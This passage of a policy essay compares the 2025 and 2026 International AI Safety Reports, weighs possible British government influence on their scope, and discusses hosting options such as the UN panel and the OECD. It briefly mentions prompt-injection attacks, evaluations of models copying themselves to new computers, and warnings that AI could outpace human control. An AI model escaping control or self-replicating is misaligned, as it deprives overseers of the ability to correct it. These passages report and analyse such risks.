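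The same section is shorter than in 2025 but no softer. It reports mixed evidence on whether retraining works and says that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital. It also lists slowing AI deployment among the proposed remedies, to give workers time to adapt. A government promoting adoption would not have asked for any of this.

Both executive summaries warn that developers cannot recall open-weight models, which are free to download, after releasing them. The 2025 summary said that open models helped research, innovation and transparency, whereas the 2026 summary credits them with "research and commercial benefits". The addition of "commercial" suits a growth agenda, but one word is weak evidence of drift.

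The evidence also changed in both directions. The Second Key Update reported that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that modified open models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse images. Moving open models from the chapter on risks to the one on risk management makes the subject look less alarming in the contents list, but the warning remains in the text.

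### Changes in the executive summaries

The executive summaries provide better evidence of drift than the chapters do, and ministers are more likely to read them. Three differences stand out.

The 2025 report twice describes risk management methods that companies can use "and regulators can require", once in the key findings and once in the executive summary. The 2026 summary has no such phrase. The 2025 report also warns that governments face competitive pressure and may invest less in managing risks when they see a trade-off with international competition. The 2026 report mentions developers' incentives to keep information private and a general pressure to prioritize speed, but it no longer says that governments may neglect the risks.

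The third difference is that the 2026 summary adds that misuse, malfunctions and disruption can "erode trust and impede adoption". This is very close to Kyle's argument that people will use AI only if they trust it. The corresponding passage in 2025 said that people could fully enjoy the benefits of AI only if its risks were managed, and did not mention trust or adoption.

All three changes would please a British minister, but they could also have innocent causes. The executive summary shrank from ten pages to three, which meant cutting many qualifications, and the full text of the 2026 edition still discusses how competition leads people to trade safety for speed. The claim about trust is common in writing about technology policy. Other governments would also have disliked the omitted criticism.

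The 2026 edition still contains statements that a government with a stalled bill would dislike. It says near the beginning that most risk management remains voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law. Its section on loss of control says policymakers must decide whether to set rules on what AI systems may access and do. Any softening of the text on Britain's behalf was therefore inconsistent.

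The 2025 report found that no method reliably prevents unsafe outputs, while the 2026 report described safeguards as "improving" but still significantly limited. This apparent softening has a good explanation. According to the Second Key Update, developers reported that attacks which hide instructions in a model's input were succeeding less often, though skilled attackers given ten attempts still got through about half the time.

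### The ministers' forewords

Ministers wrote the forewords that follow Bengio's in the full editions, while the two Key Updates have a foreword by Bengio alone. The ministers' forewords are useful for comparison because they show how the text changed where the British government certainly controlled it.

Kyle and Chappaz wrote their January 2025 foreword together. They promised that AI would grow economies and modernise public services, but they wrote mostly about safety and never used the word "security". They noted that experts disagreed about where AI was heading, and called for action to "collectively master the risks".

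A year later, Narayan called his foreword "Building a secure future for AI through international cooperation". He mentioned the AI Security Institute and looked forward to a world in which AI brings "security, opportunity and growth". He used the word "safety" only when naming the Report and never used the word "risk", although the Report is about risks.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose foreword comes next, wrote more about the dangers. He described the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as immature and wrote that countries had to fill gaps in the evidence while pursuing innovation. He connected safety with inclusion and fair access to computing power, which were India's concerns. He also said that the edition reviews the concentration of power, although no section is devoted to it.

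The British forewords therefore drifted in the way one would expect from the change in policy. The main text drifted only slightly in the same direction, with one sentence about trust and adoption followed by more than a hundred pages about what could go wrong. This is moderately good evidence that whoever wrote Narayan's foreword did not also control the chapters. It is weaker evidence against quieter influence, since an official could have steered the choice of subjects without rewriting the chapters.

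### Citations of AISI's research

If the Report had moved closer to its host, the writers might also have relied more on the host's research. Measuring this properly would mean comparing the share of each edition's references that AISI published or its staff co-wrote. A rise would still be hard to interpret, because AISI was only a year old when writing for the 2025 edition ended and had published less to cite.

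A much cruder method is to count the places where the text or a caption names AISI as a source. The 2026 sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons, reliability, loss of control and labour markets contain two. One is a chart of how well two models performed tasks they would have to complete to copy themselves to new computers. The other is a software toolkit for testing AI agents, which appears beside similar work by an American standards agency and the OECD. Neither edition names AISI in its section on cyberattacks, although AISI tests models for that danger.

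This method misses any AISI paper that the Report cites only by number, so the true figure is probably higher. The two mentions don't suggest that the Report had become an outlet for AISI's work, but they are too few to show a trend.

### Four explanations for the narrower scope

The dates are compatible with British influence, since planning for the 2026 edition began in the month that Kyle renamed AISI. Ministers would also probably not have minded losing most of the subjects that disappeared. Eleven pages on energy, water and raw materials were awkward for a government that planned to expand the AI sector. In 2025 the government was also in a public dispute with musicians and writers about whether AI companies could train models on their work without permission, so it is unlikely to have missed the section on copyright.

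If the British government had influenced the changes, we would also expect more pages on security and gentler treatment of jobs, but neither happened. British influence also doesn't explain the new section on human autonomy, where the International AI Safety Report 2026 reports that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. It cites a study that a government wanting more AI in hospitals would have preferred to leave out, in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it.

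The finding that safeguards have not kept up with capabilities fits only slightly better. The Second Key Update reports some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building them, and the 2026 edition says that reliable testing before release has become harder. This is embarrassing for an institute that tests models, but it is also a good argument for giving that institute more money, so it isn't strong evidence either way.

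If the team made the cuts to divide labour with the UN panel, we would expect it to have dropped the broad social subjects and kept the technical ones. Dropping bias, the environment and the research divide fits this explanation well, but the team kept labour markets and human autonomy, which are as broad as anything it dropped. The timing is also a slight problem for this explanation, because the UN General Assembly set up the panel only in August 2025, after planning had ended. But governments had agreed to create one the year before, so Bengio could reasonably have planned around it.

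Loss of control is the danger Bengio cares about most, but the section on it got no more space in the 2026 edition, and its summary of expert opinion became milder. The edition does describe research on the approach that his non-profit, LawZero, takes. His priorities may be a better explanation for why the subject was never at risk of being cut than for what the team cut.

Requests from readers best explain the new format. Busy officials would naturally ask for a shorter summary, more specific forecasts and practical material on preparing for accidents, and the 2026 edition has all three. It is unknown whether they also asked for less on bias, because the team does not seem to have published the responses to its consultation or a list of the people it consulted. If British officials took part and asked for a narrower report, the consultation and British influence would both explain the change.

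### How far the texts can settle the cause

All four explanations predict the most suspicious change, the loss of the section on bias, so comparing the texts on that point can't distinguish between them. Other subjects can, but the evidence from them is mixed. The labour section counts against British influence and against a strict division of work with the UN, while the length of the section on loss of control counts against Bengio's preferences as the main cause.

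Bengio and his team most likely wanted a shorter report, went back to the narrower task set at Bletchley, and kept a few broader subjects where they thought the evidence was changing quickly. British preferences may have made that choice easier without causing it. An official in the secretariat who had just heard Kyle say that AISI would not study bias was unlikely to argue for keeping those eight pages.

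The highlights of the October Key Update mention none of the six dropped subjects. The update says it covers only areas with especially significant changes, so the omission doesn't prove that the writers had already settled the scope of the next full edition. But nothing suggests that anyone removed these subjects from a late draft. If British officials influenced the choice of subjects, they most likely did so during planning, before the chapters were drafted.

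The planning papers would be much better evidence than the published text. If Bengio or several Panel members had already proposed dropping bias as a topic before the Munich speech, British influence would look very unlikely. If the idea first appeared in a note from the secretariat a few weeks after the speech, British influence would look much more plausible, even if the writers produced every later draft themselves.

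## The search for a permanent home

In January 2025, Britain promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". It didn't set a deadline, or say who had to agree or what would make a home suitable. A government that wanted to keep the Report could do so indefinitely without breaking this promise, by rejecting every proposed home as unsuitable.

### After the 2026 edition

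It is unclear whether anyone has chosen a home since then, or whether there will be a third full edition. Bengio's last documented term as Chair ended on 31 March 2026, the same day DSIT's contract with Mila was due to end. In November, *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reported no sign that his term had been renewed. Ministers may have extended both arrangements quietly, or the paperwork may be late, as it apparently was for the first contract. If ministers extended neither, the Report has had no appointed Chair since April.

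British officials still promoted the 2026 edition after that date. In June the British High Commission in Ottawa hosted a discussion of it, which Bengio opened by video call, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. A photograph with the article shows a copy of the edition on a chair next to a Union Jack cushion, which has no bearing on the science but makes the Report look less international.

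In July, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) counted the Report among the strengths that a new prime minister had inherited. Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that Britain had "shaped the state of the science of advanced AI" by convening the Report's authors. This suggests why the search for another home may be slow, since ministers have little reason to give away something that brings them influence.

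### Two reports instead of one

Experts were discussing a successor before the first full edition was finished. The Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on the subject in July 2024, and *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) sets out the resulting ideas.

They thought the interim report's British-led format had serious limits. The report left out facial recognition, recommendation algorithms and other systems that already affected many people. It covered only risks, although many governments cared at least as much about benefits. The initial mandate lasted one year. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the writers had no way to use confidential data or hear from the public.

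Pouget and colleagues also wrote that Britain had set the procedures "unilaterally", which fits poorly with the government's later claim that the Panel had agreed them.

They did not think a better single report would solve these problems, because the aims conflict. Governments are more likely to accept a text they helped write, but writing it with them takes years, and a description of frontier AI goes out of date in months. A broad scope attracts countries that care mainly about growth, but it also gives everyone more to argue about. So they proposed dividing the work.

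- The UN would produce a broad report on benefits and risks every few years. Member states would help to write it, roughly as they do at the climate panel, which would give the findings political backing.
- Another organisation would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent scientists would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. This would be the successor to the British-led report, with more countries, a permanent home and a long-term commitment of money.

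The UN could formally request the annual report as evidence for its own. Even without such a request, a good report from one government can persuade others. For example, the British government commissioned the Stern Review of 2006, an analysis of the economics of climate change, and the UN went on to use it. Unlike the AI report, though, the Stern Review never claimed a mandate from 30 countries.

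Pouget and colleagues judged possible hosts for the annual report by their competence, independence, ability to withstand political disputes, and global inclusiveness. None of the three candidates did well on all four. They rated the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, strong on competence and mixed on the rest. They rated the International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations, strong on independence and inclusiveness, but it often raises money one project at a time, which is also a weakness of the Report. A network of national AI safety institutes would withstand disputes well because its members were on friendly terms, but limiting it to those countries would exclude most of the world.

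They advised against giving the annual report to the UN, partly because the UN had no staff who knew the subject as well as AISI's did. They thought Britain might have to keep hosting it in the meantime. More than two years later, Britain's continued hosting is the only part of the plan for the annual report that has clearly happened.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist, and member states appointed 40 experts from more than 2,600 applicants. The members serve in a personal capacity. In March 2026 Bengio became co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

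The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It covers seven areas, including the economy, the environment, human rights, culture and child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel's next report is due in time for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

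The UN set up an annual report written by scientists, whereas Pouget and colleagues had recommended a slow one that governments would help to write. They had warned that the kind the UN chose might dilute the material on AI's risks without gaining much political backing. The warning about dilution seems to have been wrong. Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden thought the panel had concentrated on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and had given much less coverage to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*).

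If they are right, the division of work that Bengio gave as a reason for the narrower 2026 edition has not gone as planned. The panel's seven areas include the environment and human rights, but these subjects may still get little attention. The two reports together could then give bias less space than the 2025 edition alone did.

Bengio also works on both reports. This has a practical advantage, since Pouget and colleagues had suggested using some of the same experts to coordinate the work. But a reader can't use one report as a fully independent check on the other's view of loss of control, because both partly reflect Bengio's opinions. Ressa and the other 38 members make the UN report less dependent on his opinions, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

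### Independence without a national host

People who want to move the Report out of Britain often assume that an international body would be more independent. The UN panel is a good test of this assumption because no single government hosts it.

Tucker and colleagues did not think the panel's independence had been established. Governments created the panel and appointed its members, and it publishes on a diplomatic calendar it doesn't control. It names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund founded with money made in technology, but doesn't disclose the amounts or conditions. Its secretariat belongs to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has policy aims of its own. The panel did not explain how it chose its priorities, which Tucker and colleagues thought resembled the research interests of its most prominent members.

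They also complained that the panel had smoothed over disagreement. The panel noted only that no member endorsed every point, so readers learned little about the opinions of its 40 experts. The International AI Safety Report's 2024 rules are better in this respect because they let a dissenting adviser, such as Seoighe, publish his objection.

The critics said explicitly that none of this was evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to have been hostile to the idea. Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, disclosed that it too had received money from the Omidyar Network.

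According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including that a member would step aside from some decisions. This partly answers the complaint about members' interests, but the UN seems not to have let the public see the results. The climate panel also keeps such forms confidential, whereas the European Medicines Agency puts them in a searchable database. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The UN may have properly managed the conflicts it acknowledged, but readers would need the declarations to judge.

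Most of these complaints also apply to the British-hosted Report. Both bodies have secretariats inside offices with their own agendas, and neither publishes its experts' interests or has explained its choice of subjects well. Leaving a national host is therefore not enough to make a report independent.

The UN panel's authors have different people's wishes to worry about, since no British minister can end the panel by declining to renew a contract. Whether another government could end it depends on how much each of the four donors gave, and those amounts are missing. If each gave a quarter, the panel could probably survive the loss of any one of them. If one gave 90%, the panel would depend on that donor almost as much as the Report depends on Britain.

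Moving the Report would also leave some of its Chair's British ties in place. By February 2026 AISI's Alignment Project was funding research that Bengio leads at LawZero, his non-profit. According to Kahl, the government told the House of Lords that the grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, nearly as much as the whole contract with Mila for the 2026 edition. It added that the project's advisory board, on which Bengio sits, has no role in choosing grants, and the money goes to LawZero rather than to him. That is a good answer to any suggestion that he helped to fund himself, but AISI would still be funding work at LawZero if the Report moved to the OECD.

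### Britain under Burnham

The government hosting the Report has also changed. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his government merged DSIT into the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI is probably now in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries. MLex reported that AISI's work would move there, and by September Narayan, who had become AI minister with a seat in the Cabinet, was writing letters from the Cabinet Office. It is less clear which department is responsible for the Report. If AISI took the secretariat to the Cabinet Office and the contracts stayed with the business department, the Chair would have to deal with two sets of ministers.

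The renewed interest in safety began before Burnham. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). AISI had just shown that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments wanted to learn from AISI.

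Burnham admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. But by September he was offering Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Britain leads the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027.

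On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was near a dangerous tipping point. The day before, AISI had sent him a letter about companies using AI to build their next models. AISI staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

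Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, published by 10 Downing Street, lists four aims for it: humans stay in control of AI, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also called for a bill in the next session. It identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal right to examine models before release. The committee wanted a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to pause risky training and block deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security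 Bill*. Its main economic argument was the one Kyle had made in Munich, that people won't adopt AI unless they trust it, but the committee also concluded that trust requires binding rules, which Kyle had avoided saying.

The government has not accepted this. In September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration, which does not commit him to any of them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported in December that ministers would seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated law. Such an agreement could take a long time. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to prevent a loss of control over AI, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.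 Trump had said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

British policy has therefore moved back toward safety in diplomacy, but hardly at all in legislation. It also has not returned to the broader concerns that ministers acknowledged at Bletchley. Human control comes first among the four aims, and none of them mentions bias or discrimination.

In 2025 the worry was that a government pursuing growth would want milder warnings. Burnham's government would want strong warnings about loss of control, because such warnings support the case for the agreement he is trying to negotiate. Bengio would probably write them anyway, and the evidence may well justify them, so their presence in another edition would not show whether Britain had influenced it. A sceptical reader would learn more from passages that undercut the new policy, such as findings that AISI's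 tests often miss dangerous behaviour or that countries could not verify whether others were keeping to a compact.

Burnham's plans could also make a move more likely. An honest broker needs evidence the other parties trust, and Chinese negotiators may be more willing to accept the Report if Britain has given up control of the Report's secretariat and funding. But the same plans make the Report more useful to Britain, and ministers may not want to hand it over in the middle of a negotiation.

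### Possible hosts compared

The table compares four options on the five ways a host could influence the text. The first two columns describe the existing arrangements for the Report and the UN panel. The last two are partly guesses, since nobody has published terms for either.

| Channel | Britain | UN | OECD | Rotating or joint host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial control | The Chair decides, though the published rules may have lapsed | Unclear how members settle disputes or whether states can filter the text | Members usually work by consensus and might want to approve the text | The Chair could keep the final say if all hosts agreed |
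| Money | One government, on short contracts | Three governments and a private fund, in unknown shares | Mostly its 38 members | Several governments, at once or in turn |
| Staff | Mostly AISI, which also advises ministers | A UN office with its own policy aims | Permanent staff used to annual reports | New staff each time, or a team split between countries |
| Scope | Narrow, after consultation | Broad | Probably more on the economy | Each host might add its favourite subject |
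| Choice of people | Ministers appoint the Chair, who picks the writers | The Secretary-General proposes members and states appoint them | Officials or member governments | Hosts would have to agree on a Chair |

Britain does best on editorial control, at least under the written rules. The 2024 principles gave one scientist the final say, and governments might not agree to that again if they had to negotiate new rules. A move that spread the funding more widely could also give more governments a chance to weaken the text.

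The OECD would be a competent host, but one of its members, the United States, declined to back the 2026 edition. If taking on the Report required a consensus of members, the American government could block the move. China is not a member and would be unlikely to join as an equal partner, so the OECD might look no more neutral to Beijing than Britain does.

Rotating the host would prevent any one government from punishing the authors by withholding future money. If India paid for one edition and Switzerland for the next, neither would be funding the edition that followed its own. But each host would have to assemble a secretariat, and inexperienced staff might leave the Chair with more work and less time to notice what the staff had changed. Hosts would also be strongly tempted to make their edition match the theme of a summit.

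Joint hosting would keep experienced staff and reduce the reliance on Britain. In the simplest version, Canada would pay for the writers and for Mila's part of the secretariat. Bengio has long advised the Canadian government, so this would replace some of the dependence on Britain with dependence on Canada. Still, if the two governments wanted different things, the authors could seek support from one when the other objected to a passage.

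AISI is hard to replace, but its staff, unlike those of an OECD secretariat, have a reason to avoid offending Anthropic or OpenAI, both of which the Report assesses. AISI relies on companies to let it test their models voluntarily, and Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Mythos. If Parliament gave officials a legal right to examine models, as the committee wants, staff would have much less reason to worry about offending the companies.

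Cost should not stop Britain from improving the terms while it remains the host. The Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. The £720,000 contract with Mila was therefore worth little more than 1% of AISI's annual spending. Ministers could pay for five editions at that price with a single grant of £3.6 million that they could not take back. That would remove most of the financial incentive to please ministers without moving the Report, although they would still appoint the Chair.
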